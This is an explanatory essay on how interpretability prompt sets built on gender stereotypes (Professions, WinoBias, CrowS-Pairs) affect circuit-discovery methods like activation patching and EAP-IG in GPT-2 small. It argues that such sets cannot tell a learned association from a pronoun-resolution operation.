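# Stereotypes in Interpretability Prompt Sets and What the Discovered Circuits Compute

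## How circuits are found, and how a stereotype can enter

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by taking apart the computation inside it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to reverse engineering a compiled program into source code that a person can read. Much of the field's work on language models concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model's network of components and connections that researchers identify as producing a given behaviour, such as choosing the right pronoun.

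Researchers find a circuit by running the model on a task dataset, which is a set of short prompts. They usually build the prompts from templates, or fixed sentences with a slot to fill. Many of these prompts are about people with jobs. One of the most common is "The nurse said that", with "she" as the expected next word. The link between "nurse" and "she" is a social association that the model learned from its training text, not a rule of English.

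This is no problem in a study of bias, where the association is the subject. But researchers also use such prompts to study an abstract operation, such as linking a pronoun to the person it refers to. A circuit found on them might carry out that operation or only reproduce the association. How easily researchers can mistake one for the other depends on how they find circuits.

### How a transformer predicts the next word

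Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one.

The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. The running list at each position is called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. A layer has two parts, the attention heads and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of neurons, units that each output a single number. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits.

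In "The nurse said that", the final word, "that", has no gender. The information that makes "she" more likely than "he" has to reach the final position from "nurse", and only attention heads can carry it there, as *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) points out. That study looked at GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. The model became the usual choice for circuit work because it is tiny by present standards.

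Researchers represent such a model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output is part of the second node's input. Each node's input is the sum of all earlier nodes' outputs, so there are many edges. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a small subset of these edges that still connects the input to the logits.

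### Patching a single pair of prompts

Activation patching is the basic tool for finding which parts of a model matter. An activation is what a component outputs on a particular prompt. Patching replaces it with the same component's activation from another prompt to see how the model's answer changes.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to gender bias in GPT-2. In its running example, the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that". After "The man said that", "she" gets 2.4% and "he" 31.5%. The paper uses the ratio of the two probabilities. Most later studies use the logit difference, here the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", which equals the natural logarithm of that ratio. The logit difference is about +2.0 for the nurse prompt and −2.6 for the man prompt, a gap of 4.6.

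An experiment on this pair goes as follows:

1. Run the model on "The man said that", the contrast prompt, and save the activations. (Papers also call this the corrupted or counterfactual prompt.)
2. Run the model on "The nurse said that", but overwrite the output of one component, say one attention head, with its saved value. Let everything after it run as usual.
3. Read off the new logit difference and compare it with +2.0.
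4. Undo the change and repeat with the next component.

In an invented example, patching one head lowers the logit difference from 2.0 to 0.5. That head accounts for about a third of the gap between the two prompts' logit differences. If the difference stays at 2.0, the head may be irrelevant to the choice of pronoun, or another head may be compensating for it.

Patching also works in the other direction, by putting activations from the nurse prompt into a run on the man prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not equivalent. Putting contrast activations into the original run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while the reverse shows which are sufficient to restore it. The first kind of experiment can miss two heads that do the same job in parallel, because removing either one changes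 little. The second kind misses heads that the model needs together, because restoring only one has no effect.

The logit difference cancels out the effect of a component that raises the scores of "she" and "he" equally, perhaps because a pronoun is likely to come next. However, a patch that merely damages the model tends to bring the two scores closer together, which can look like a real effect, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each score separately.

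They also stress that patching only finds components that handle the difference between the two prompts. In their example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts of the model that treat the two names differently. It misses any part that detects that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because that part does the same thing in both runs.

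A related technique, ablation, switches a component off. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Others replace the output with its average over many prompts, or with its value on another prompt, which is the same as patching. Most circuit studies prefer these replacements because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on the component's usual output.

### From one component to a whole circuit

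Testing every edge this way takes at least one model run per edge for each prompt, which is slow for GPT-2 small and impractical for larger models. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a study of gender circuits in two models with seven and eight billion parameters, reports that 10,000 edges are less than 1% of the total, so the total is more than a million.

The usual way out is to estimate the effect of each patch instead of measuring it. The estimate relies on gradients. A gradient is a slope: it gives the rate at which the model's final result changes when one quantity inside the model changes slightly. If we know how much an edge's message differs between the two prompts, and how steeply the result responds to that message, multiplying the two gives a rough idea of what a patch would do. This is edge attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues improved on it with edge attribution patching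 with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, which scores the edge from node *u* to node *v* as

$$\left(a_u^{\text{man}} - a_u^{\text{nurse}}\right)\cdot\frac{g_v(x_1) + g_v(x_2) + \dots + g_v(x_m)}{m}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $a_u^{\text{nurse}}$ is the output of node *u* on the original prompt and $a_u^{\text{man}}$ is its output on the contrast prompt, so the first bracket is the change in the message.
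- $g_v$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of node *v*. The loss is a number that rises as the behaviour gets weaker, here the logit difference with its sign reversed.
- $x_1$ to $x_m$ are blends of the two whole prompts, made by mixing their embeddings. Blend number $k$ is $k/m$ "nurse" and the rest "man", so the last one is the original prompt itself.
- $m$ is the number of blends. Hanna and colleagues use five.

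EAP-IG averages the slope over the five blends, whereas the older method takes it only at the original prompt. For example, a message might be a single number, 2 for the nurse prompt and −1 for the man prompt, so patching changes it by −3. If the loss is flat at the nurse prompt, the slope there is zero and the older method scores the edge at −3 × 0 = 0, however much the edge matters closer to the man prompt. If the slopes at the five blends average −0.4, EAP-IG scores the edge at −3 × −0.4 = 1.2, which predicts that patching it would lower the logit difference by 1.2.

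EAP-IG did best on average at locating circuits in *MIB*, a benchmark that compares interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). But it only estimates patching scores, and on Hanna and colleagues' own gender-bias task, circuits built from real patching scores beat the estimated ones at sizes up to 500 edges. The estimated circuits did eventually recover more than 80% of the behaviour.

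Once every edge has a score, Hanna and colleagues assemble a circuit by starting at the logits and repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the part already built. They build circuits of various sizes and look for the smallest that recovers at least 85% of the full model's behaviour. Veloso and Schütze use a threshold of 80%, as does *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which considers only circuits with at most 5% of the model's edges.

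The quantity that has to clear the threshold is faithfulness. To measure it, researchers leave the circuit working, ablate everything outside it and read off the logit difference, $D$. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$\frac{D(\text{circuit}) - D(\text{fully ablated model})}{D(\text{full model}) - D(\text{fully ablated model})}$$

A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model. If ablation swaps in activations from the contrast prompt, ablating the whole model is the same as running it on the contrast prompt.

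The faithfulness score depends on where the formula places zero. Hanna and colleagues took 986 gender-bias prompts from Vig and colleagues' Professions dataset, with equal numbers of male- and female-stereotyped jobs. The contrast prompts replace a female-stereotyped job with "man" and a male-stereotyped one with "woman". On the original prompts, GPT-2 small favours the stereotyped pronoun by an average logit difference of 0.88. On the contrast prompts the figure is −3.22, a much stronger preference for the other pronoun. The scale therefore runs from −3.22, which scores 0, to 0.88, which scores 1, a distance of 4.10. A circuit with an average logit difference of zero, which on balance does not stereotype, would score 3.22 / 4.10, or 0.79. At the 85% threshold the average logit difference is only about 0.27, so a circuit can count as highly faithful on this task while showing less than a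 third of the full model's bias.

The faithfulness score also depends on the choice of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in how researchers measure faithfulness often change the score significantly. A score of 0.85 therefore means little unless the reader knows which contrast prompts and ablation method produced it.

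### A task with an operation behind it

The best-known circuit in a language model has nothing to do with gender. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task goes by the name of indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because a simple algorithm solves it:

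1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

This is an example of an intended operation, the abstract computation that researchers say a task tests. Wang and colleagues traced the computation back from the logits and found groups of attention heads that match the steps. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

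Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model by replacing its activations with their averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The circuit then reached 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, with no baseline subtracted from either. They also tested individual heads and found that the name mover heads copy names in general, not just in these sentences.

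The account still has gaps. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports that when both names are repeated, the model still ranks the right name higher about 89% of the time, although the algorithm should fail.

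The task's dataset makes it hard to use word association as a shortcut. The names are random, so "Mary" is the right answer in some sentences and the wrong one in others. To do well across the dataset, a model has to use how the names are arranged in each sentence.

### Two kinds of gender

Prompts about people and pronouns are different, because the subject of the sentence alone often points to the answer. Factual gender is part of a word's meaning, as when "woman" goes with "she" and "man" with "he". Stereotypical gender comes from a word's social associations, as when "nurse" goes with "she" and "pilot" with "he". (Veloso and Schütze use these terms and note that linguists call them lexical and social gender.) Swapping the expected pronoun shows the difference. "The nurse finished his shift" is ordinary English about a male nurse, but in "The woman finished his shift", the shift has to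 belong to somebody else.

Circuit researchers have studied factual gender, stereotypes, and cases in between. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a pronoun circuit found on first names, with prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". Veloso and Schütze count names as factual gender, though they concede that a name can mislead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces how a model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". According to the paper, the model has to know that princesses are mostly associated with female pronouns. "Princess" is a clear case of factual gender, but the same description would fit "nurse". A language model learns both links from patterns in text, and the prompt doesn't indicate which is a matter of meaning and which is a stereotype.

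The pair behind this section's example combines both kinds of gender, since "nurse" carries stereotypical gender and "man" factual gender. Researchers still use the pair in this form. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding circuits, tests its method on indirect object identification and on a task that contrasts occupations with "man" and "woman". It describes the second task as predicting the pronoun that refers to the subject of the sentence, which sounds like an operation. But it also says that the correct answer reflects the occupation's stereotypical gender, which is an association. A circuit could score well on such prompts by working out whom the pronoun refers to and what is known about that person, or by passing along a learned link from "nurse" to "she", so a high score alone doesn't show which of the two the researchers have found.

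## How the prompt sets are built

Most gender prompts in circuit research derive from the Professions dataset, a small set of sentences that Vig and colleagues built in 2020 to measure bias. Later researchers used it to test circuit-finding methods. WinoBias, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also come from bias research, but their sentences work differently. Whether a model can do well on a set by association alone depends largely on how the set was built.

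### The Professions dataset

Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates with a list of job words. They took some templates from Lu and colleagues (2020) and added several of their own. Each template consists of "The", a job, a verb phrase, and either "that" or "because". Six end in "that", as in "The nurse whispered that", and eleven end in "because", as in "The nurse was promoted because". A pronoun for the person just mentioned fits naturally after either ending.

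The job words come from Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), who studied gender bias in word embeddings. Crowd workers rated each word from −1 to 1 on two scales. Definitionality measures gender as part of the word's meaning, and stereotypicality measures gender as a social association. "Actress" is definitionally female and "nurse" is stereotypically female, so the two scales match the distinction between factual and stereotypical gender.

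Vig and colleagues kept only the words from this list that are single tokens in GPT-2. That left 169 words and 17 × 169 = 2,873 sentences. Their appendix classes 130 of the words as male, 29 as female and 10, such as "student" and "musician", as neutral. Some of the words are not jobs, such as "acquaintance", "teenager", "prisoner" and "dad". *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* describes a version with 299 professions and 5,083 sentences, which is probably longer because it keeps words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens.

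The appendix marks eleven words on the list as gendered by definition, including "actress", "nun", "waitress", "monk" and "policeman". Vig and colleagues excluded these words when they calculated the total effect, their overall measure of bias, but kept them on the published list. Deciding which words to mark is partly a matter of judgment, as "congressman" is not marked. Anyone who reuses the list has to decide how to handle the gendered words.

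The total effect measures how replacing the job in a sentence with "man" or "woman" changes the ratio of the counter-stereotypical pronoun's probability to the stereotypical pronoun's. It is the ratio after the replacement divided by the ratio before, minus one. For "The nurse said that", the total effect is about 93. The average over the dataset is 112 for GPT-2 small but only 0.12 for a copy with random weights, so GPT-2 small must have learned these associations in training.

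### A stereotype scored as the correct answer

Hanna and colleagues turned the Professions dataset into a benchmark task called "gender bias". They balanced male- and female-stereotyped jobs, which left 986 of the 2,704 sentences.

The set may include all 29 words on the female list, because 29 words in 17 templates, matched by as many male items, would give exactly 986 items. If so, the benchmark contains "actress", "nun" and "waitress", and for about one female item in ten, "she" would follow from the word's meaning rather than a stereotype. Veloso and Schütze, by contrast, keep stereotype prompts in a separate subset.

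Hanna and colleagues ran the pronoun task alongside five others, including one where the model must complete "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". They score both tasks by the logit difference between the expected answer and the alternative. The expected answer is a fact in the capital task, but in the nurse example it is whichever pronoun fits the stereotype. Hanna and colleagues say that the pronoun task measures bias, but in their formulas they treat the result as task performance, just as they do for capitals.

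Under this metric, a model that is equally ready to write "he" or "she" after "The nurse said that" scores zero, the same as a model that can't do the task at all. A model that prefers "he", which is also good English, gets a negative score, and a more stereotyped model counts as better at the task.

The scoring rule also affects which components look useful. Some edges in a model push towards the stereotyped pronoun, while others push against it and so count as harmful to performance on this task. The harmful edges can still enter the circuit because Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score. They note that choosing only edges with high positive scores would give a better-performing circuit. On this task, that circuit would be more stereotyped than the one they report, and perhaps more stereotyped than the model itself.

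GPT-2 small's average logit difference in favor of the expected answer is also much smaller on the gender task than on the factual task. On the capitals, the difference is 6.12 in favor of the right country, and on the contrast prompts it is 6.72 in favor of the other country. These averages are close because both answers are facts. On the gender task, where only the contrast prompts have factual gender, the averages are 0.88 and 3.22.

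The task was still in use in 2026, when *Beyond Patching* included it among twelve tasks for comparing circuit-finding methods. In its sample item, the prompt is "The photographer wished that", the correct answer is "she" and the contrast prompt is "The man wished that". The paper places the task in a family it calls "Gendered Coreference", together with a task built on first names. (Coreference means that two expressions refer to the same person or thing.)

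*Beyond Patching* also rewords each prompt in five ways, for example by starting with "Apparently" or "Earlier that day". Its rules forbid "he", "she", "man", "woman" and similar words in the added text, because they would give the answer away. This is a sensible precaution, but in this task the job itself gives the answer away. "Photographer" is the only word in the prompt that points to "she", so rewording the rest doesn't remove the cue.

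### WinoBias and the two types of sentence

Unlike the Professions dataset, WinoBias (Zhao et al., 2018) has right answers that don't depend on the stereotype. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, and the model has to work out which of them the sentence's one pronoun refers to. The sentences come in pairs that differ only in the gender of the pronoun, so each pair has one pro-stereotypical and one counter-stereotypical item.

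In type 2 sentences, syntax determines who the pronoun refers to. For example, in "The farmer visited the librarian and asked him about the library hours," "him" has to refer to the librarian, because the sentence would say "himself" if the farmer were asking himself. This item is counter-stereotypical, since people tend to think of librarians as women. Replacing "him" with "her" makes the item pro-stereotypical, but the pronoun still refers to the librarian.

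In type 1 sentences, syntax allows the pronoun to refer to either person, so the model needs knowledge of the world to resolve it. Vig and colleagues give the example "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". "She" is presumably the nurse if the continuation is "was caring" and the farmer if it is "was screaming", since a person who examines injuries may well be caring and a person with injuries may scream.

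Researchers usually report the gap in accuracy between pro-stereotypical and counter-stereotypical items, which would be zero for a model that relied only on syntax and world knowledge. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, asked five open-weight models which person the pronoun referred to. Accuracy was between 6.7 and 29.2 percentage points higher on the pro-stereotypical items. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, so even models far larger than GPT-2 small use stereotypes to resolve pronouns.

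The design helps only if the scoring uses it. Vig and colleagues cut type 1 sentences off after the pronoun and compared the probabilities of the two continuations. The text up to that point doesn't establish who "she" is, so neither continuation is wrong. They called "was caring" the stereotypical continuation and measured how strongly the model preferred it.

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* uses type 2 sentences, which have a right answer, but measures how often the model gives the whole pro-stereotypical sentence a higher probability than the whole counter-stereotypical one. This doesn't test whether the model finds the right answer. A model could resolve every pronoun correctly and still do badly because "librarian" and "her" occur together more often in its training text. The same sentences can therefore test an operation or an association,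 depending on what the researchers measure.

### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

StereoSet (Nadeem and colleagues, 2021) and CrowS-Pairs (Nangia and colleagues, 2020) are general stereotype benchmarks that go beyond occupations. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, quote a fill-in-the-blank sentence from StereoSet: "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys". Here the model completes a generalization about girls instead of resolving a pronoun, and the researchers check whether it prefers a stereotypical completion.

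CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. An invented example is "The women spent the afternoon gossiping" and "The men spent the afternoon gossiping". The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, so 0.5 means no overall preference. GPT-2 small scores 0.58 on the gender items.

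That figure comes from a revised version of the benchmark. In an inventory of pitfalls in fairness benchmarks, Blodgett and colleagues (2021) identified problems with the validity of CrowS-Pairs. Névéol and colleagues (2022) then released an updated version that addresses these and other problems. An item is valid if it measures the stereotype it is supposed to measure. In the invented pair, a model might instead prefer one sentence because "the men" or "the women" is the more common phrase, regardless of what it has learned about gossip.

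Neither benchmark suits patching as well as the Professions dataset does. Patching works best with two prompts whose tokens line up and a single position where the answer appears, whereas CrowS-Pairs compares whole sentences. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that, for methods that score each position separately, adding up scores across examples only makes sense if, say, the third token plays the same role in all of them. Sentences from a single template meet this condition automatically, so circuit researchers have a practical reason to prefer templates, even where more varied sentences would be a better test.

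### Where the labels come from

To score a prompt as stereotypical, someone must first decide which jobs count as male and which as female. The Professions dataset relies on crowd ratings. WinoBias uses figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, as does Winogender, a smaller set of the same kind from 2018. Winogender also includes estimates of gender drawn from text.

Crowd ratings reflect what people believe about a job, employment figures show who does it, and estimates from text come closest to what a language model learns from. These sources can disagree. The female list in the Professions dataset contains "photographer", "poet", "baker" and "treasurer", which many readers would hesitate to call women's jobs.

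Vig and colleagues checked how well the labels predict GPT-2's behavior. For the Professions dataset, the correlation between the crowd ratings and the logarithm of the total effect was between 0.35 and 0.45, depending on model size. For WinoBias and Winogender, the corresponding correlation with the occupations' gender statistics was only 0.17 to 0.26. They suggest that these sets may be too small or their sentences too complex for a closer match. The labels are therefore at best a moderate guide to the model's associations.

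A mismatch between the stereotype labels and the model's own associations matters when researchers use the labels as an answer key. Suppose GPT-2 associates "photographer" with "he", but the benchmark's label is "she". The model's answer is scored as an error even though it follows an association, and components that carry that association would count as working against the task. Researchers have documented the loose fit between labels and models, but not how much it distorts the resulting circuits, so this distortion remains a risk.

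Winogender sentences mention one person by occupation and another as a participant, but the dataset has no gender statistics for labeling the participant's stereotype. Vig and colleagues treated it as the opposite of the occupation's stereotype, which they call a simplifying assumption.

A third option is to select prompts by the model's output. For their WinoBias circuits, Haklay and colleagues used items on which the model gives the biased, wrong answer. This makes sense for a study of bias because it ensures that the model is stereotyping on every prompt. But a circuit found this way can only show what happens when the model follows the stereotype, not how it gets the other items right or whether it uses the same components to do so.

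### What the filters remove

The single-token filter lets researchers swap "nurse" for "man" without changing the prompt's length, so every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Vig and colleagues also used the filter to simplify processing and focus on common professions.

The filter does change the list, however. Vig and colleagues' version has 169 words, while the longer version has 299. "Housekeeper", "librarian" and "receptionist" all appear in WinoBias but not in Vig and colleagues' list, probably because GPT-2 splits them into several tokens. Tokenizers tend to give common words a token of their own, and models have had the most chance to learn the associations of common words, so the filter could favor words with strong associations. This is a plausible risk, but confirming it would require comparing the short list with the long one.

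Researchers also often drop the prompts that a model gets wrong. Haklay and colleagues did so when they studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues used prompts such as "diamonds, and other", where the model should name the category. They similarly excluded prompts on which GPT-2 small barely preferred the right answers, which left 198. This is reasonable on such tasks, because there is no point in looking for the mechanism of an ability the model doesn't have.

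On a task where the stereotype is the correct answer, the same filter would remove every job for which the model has no stereotype, or the opposite one, and keep the jobs with the clearest associations. Hanna and colleagues describe no such filter for their gender-bias task, only the balancing of male and female jobs, so the problem is hypothetical for that benchmark.

For WinoBias it is documented. Vig and colleagues removed all examples with a negative total effect, meaning that swapping the pronoun moved the model against the stereotype. They also removed the weakest quarter of the remaining examples. Unless they say otherwise, their results refer to this filtered set. The effect of the filter on the 160 usable development examples was as follows:

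| Model | Examples kept (of 160) | Total effect, all examples | Total effect, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 61 | 0.012 | 0.118 |
| GPT-2 small | 87 | 0.115 | 0.249 |
| GPT-2 medium | 99 | 0.474 | 0.774 |
| GPT-2 large | 94 | 0.427 | 0.751 |
| GPT-2 XL | 101 | 0.660 | 1.049 |

Filtering the examples more than doubles the measured bias of GPT-2 small and raises that of the distilled model, the smallest of the five, tenfold. It also leaves each model with a different set of sentences. Vig and colleagues publish results with and without filtering, and larger models tend to show more bias in both. But anyone who searches for components using the filtered examples is working with sentences chosen because the model stereotypes on them.

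### Seventeen ways of saying the same thing

The last of these construction choices is the small number of templates. The Professions dataset has 17, and they vary little in ways that matter. The job is always the second word and the only noun that refers to a person, and "nurse" has the same expected answer in all 17 sentences. A circuit could therefore ignore everything except the job and still give the expected answer every time.

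*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* warns that components found on template-based sets such as WinoBias or Professions may not generalize, because components behind one form of gender bias may not contribute to another. Consistent with this warning, it reports that the relevant attention heads for the Professions dataset were mostly in GPT-2 small's final layers, whereas Vig and colleagues, using WinoBias and Winogender, had found the important heads in the same model's middle layers. Three different methods gave the final-layer result, and five of the top ten heads were the same for all three.

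The paper concludes that the choice of dataset influences which components a method picks out. This is likely, but the comparison shows only that circuits from different prompt sets can disagree. It can't show that the templates are responsible, because the two studies also differed in method and task. Vig and colleagues replaced attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a head attends to each earlier word, while the later study replaced the heads' outputs. In one study the model had to predict a pronoun, and in the other it had to continue after one.

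### When a prompt looks like a test

The prompt sets also differ in how obviously they are about gender. "The nurse said that" could come from any story, while "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys" is plainly about gender. Gao and Kreiss tested whether this difference affects the measurement. They gave six open-weight, instruction-tuned models short descriptions of people with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they".

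The prompts varied in whether they mentioned gender and whether they contained an instruction. The plainest version was "There is a person with long hair." With an instruction, it began "Complete the following description", and the most explicit version added "while inferring the described person's gender". There were four types of task: completing a text, naming the first word that comes to mind, choosing a word from a list and choosing a sentence from a list. Some combinations were impossible because choosing from a list requires an instruction, which left eleven.

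To compare two versions of a prompt, Gao and Kreiss added up the changes in the three pronouns' shares and halved the result:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{he}}| + |\Delta_{\text{she}}| + |\Delta_{\text{they}}|}{2}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the difference in one pronoun's share between the two versions. For example, if "he" falls from 70% to 20%, "she" stays at 10% and "they" rises from 20% to 70%, the shift is (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. A shift of 0 means the wording made no difference, and a shift of 1 means no pronoun has a share in both versions.

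Most models averaged about 0.5. Mentioning gender had an effect of around 0.6 on most models but little effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding an instruction had a smaller and less regular effect. Across the models, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely, with "she" in between.

Gao and Kreiss made small changes to two existing benchmarks. In one, models must choose between men and women in questions such as who is more likely to be an expert on a subject. When they put "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each prompt, Flan-T5-large's bias score on one part of the benchmark fell from 0.42 to −0.10, which reversed the direction of the measured bias.

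Differences between the prompts explain some of the shift in the main experiment more simply than a reaction to being tested does. "The word that immediately comes to mind" and "the gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind" are different questions, so their answers should differ. In the sample prompts for the multiple-choice task, the neutral version offers "He" and "She" among the options, while the version that mentions pronouns offers "He" and "They". If the experiment used these options throughout, the version that mentions pronouns would favor "they" on that task. Gao and Kreiss think the shift requires only that bias tests differ from ordinary text and that models have learned different patterns for each. They don't claim that the models know they are being tested.

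Marcuzzi and colleagues found that bias scores can change even when the content of a prompt stays the same. They inserted mistakes typical of English learners into WinoBias sentences, making the same mistakes in both sentences of each pair. At an error rate of 30%, the accuracy gap of the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 6.7 to 12.2 points.

The Professions prompts contain no instruction and no mention of gender, so they are closest to Gao and Kreiss's plainest condition. GPT-2 small was also not instruction-tuned. Gao and Kreiss's finding is therefore less of a problem for circuits found on these prompts than for comparisons between the prompts and a more explicit benchmark such as StereoSet.

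However, the usual metric, the logit difference between "she" and "he", ignores "they". In the invented case above, the share of "she" didn't change, but the logit difference would rise from about −1.9 to −0.7. A researcher who looked only at that number would think the model's preference for men had shrunk by almost two thirds, when the model had moved probability from "he" to "they". This hardly matters in older models such as the distilled GPT-2, where "they" never gets more than 4.2% after "The {profession} said that". In newer models, which use "they" more readily, the metric could make a change of wording look like a change in the stereotype.

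## Why a prompt set can fail to tell an operation from an association

A model can often reach the right pronoun in more than one way. If no prompt in a set brings these ways into conflict, patching experiments on the set can't show which one the model uses. The argument has four steps:

1. Patching shows which components affect the output on the prompts that researchers chose, when they swap in activations from the contrast prompts that they chose.
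2. If two algorithms give the same answer on all these prompts, on all the contrast prompts and on every mixture of the two that patching creates, they predict the same patching results.
3. On pro-stereotypical items, following the context and following the stereotype lead to the same answer.
4. Pro-stereotypical items alone therefore can't show which of the two a circuit does.

Patching changes values in the middle of a computation, where two algorithms can differ even if their final answers agree. Suppose the prompt is "The nurse finished her shift and said that" and the contrast prompt is "The mechanic finished his shift and said that". One component might carry the gender of the earlier pronoun ("her" or "his") and another the gender that people associate with the job. Both values are female on the nurse prompt and male on the mechanic prompt, so patching either component from the mechanic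 prompt into the nurse prompt pushes the model towards "he". The researcher learns that the component matters, but not which cue it carries.

Prompts in the Professions dataset, such as "The nurse said that", contain no earlier pronoun, so nothing in them could contradict the stereotype. The dataset therefore has no counter-stereotypical items for testing a circuit.

### An invented example

Imagine a model that chooses between "he" and "she" using two cues. One is the context, here the earlier pronoun, which also determines the correct answer. The other is the stereotype attached to the job. The cues affect the logit difference, here the correct pronoun's score minus the other's, as follows:

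- The context always adds 2.
- The stereotype adds 2 on pro-stereotypical items, such as "The nurse finished her shift and said that". It subtracts 2 on counter-stereotypical items, such as "The nurse finished his shift and said that".
- Without either cue, the logit difference is 0.

The full model then scores 4 on the pro-stereotypical items. On the counter-stereotypical items it scores 0, which means that it has no preference. Now suppose that one researcher finds a circuit that carries only the context, and another finds a circuit that carries only the stereotype:

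| | Pro-stereotypical items | Counter-stereotypical items | Average, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Context-only circuit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stereotype-only circuit | 2 | −2 | 0 |

On the pro-stereotypical items, both circuits recover 50% of the full model's score, so the results look identical. On the counter-stereotypical items, one circuit gives the right answer every time and the other gives the wrong one. (The percentage is no use there, because the full model scores 0 and the formula would divide by zero. The researchers have to compare the logit differences themselves.)

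Adding counter-stereotypical items to the dataset is not enough if researchers then average over all the items. In the last column, the context-only circuit has a faithfulness of 100%, even though it leaves out the stereotype that prevents the model from answering half the items. The stereotype's effects of +2 and −2 cancel out in the average. A search method that averages each edge's positive and negative scores over the dataset could miss the stereotype for the same reason.

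The pooled figure also depends on the mix of items in the prompt set. If 90% of the items are pro-stereotypical, the full model averages 3.6, and the two circuits recover 56% and 44% of that, although neither the model nor the circuits have changed. Researchers therefore need to report results for each kind of item separately.

Average scores have also hidden differences between prompts in real circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that the circuit for indirect object identification works well on average but not on many individual prompts. The circuit also recovers more of the model's behavior when the names come in one order than in the other. A few prompts had faithfulness scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. The paper recommends reporting the worst case as well as the average.

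### Association, operation or both

A circuit found on gender prompts could carry only the association, only the operation, or a mixture. In the invented example, the two scores are enough to work out which. If $P$ is a circuit's score on pro-stereotypical items and $C$ its score on counter-stereotypical items, then $P$ is the context's contribution plus the stereotype's, and $C$ is the context's contribution minus the stereotype's. Therefore

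$$\text{context} = \frac{P + C}{2}, \qquad \text{stereotype} = \frac{P - C}{2}$$

A circuit that scores 2 and −2 has a context contribution of 0, so it carries only the association. One that scores 2 and 2 has a stereotype contribution of 0. One that scores 3 and 1 has a context contribution of 2 and a stereotype contribution of 1. The calculation works best if both kinds of item use the same jobs, since the stereotype has to be equally strong in both.

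A normal circuit search on this model would most likely find a mixture. Neither cue alone gets beyond 50% on the pro-stereotypical items, well below the usual threshold of 80% or 85%, so the search would keep adding edges until the circuit carried both. Real models may also be mixtures. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) closely approximated the pronoun choices of ten models by adding up separate weights for the context, the stereotype and the most recent pronoun.

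Their third cue points to a gap in the invented example. In "The nurse finished his shift and said that", a model could produce "he" by repeating the last pronoun, without working out whom it refers to. A stereotype contribution of zero therefore rules out the stereotype but doesn't show that the model performs the operation. Showing that would also require prompts with a second person who has a different pronoun.

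### If the cues don't simply add up

The calculation assumes that the two contributions are independent and add up. This is a reasonable starting point because every component in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. But later layers take the sum as input, so the effect of one cue may depend on the other.

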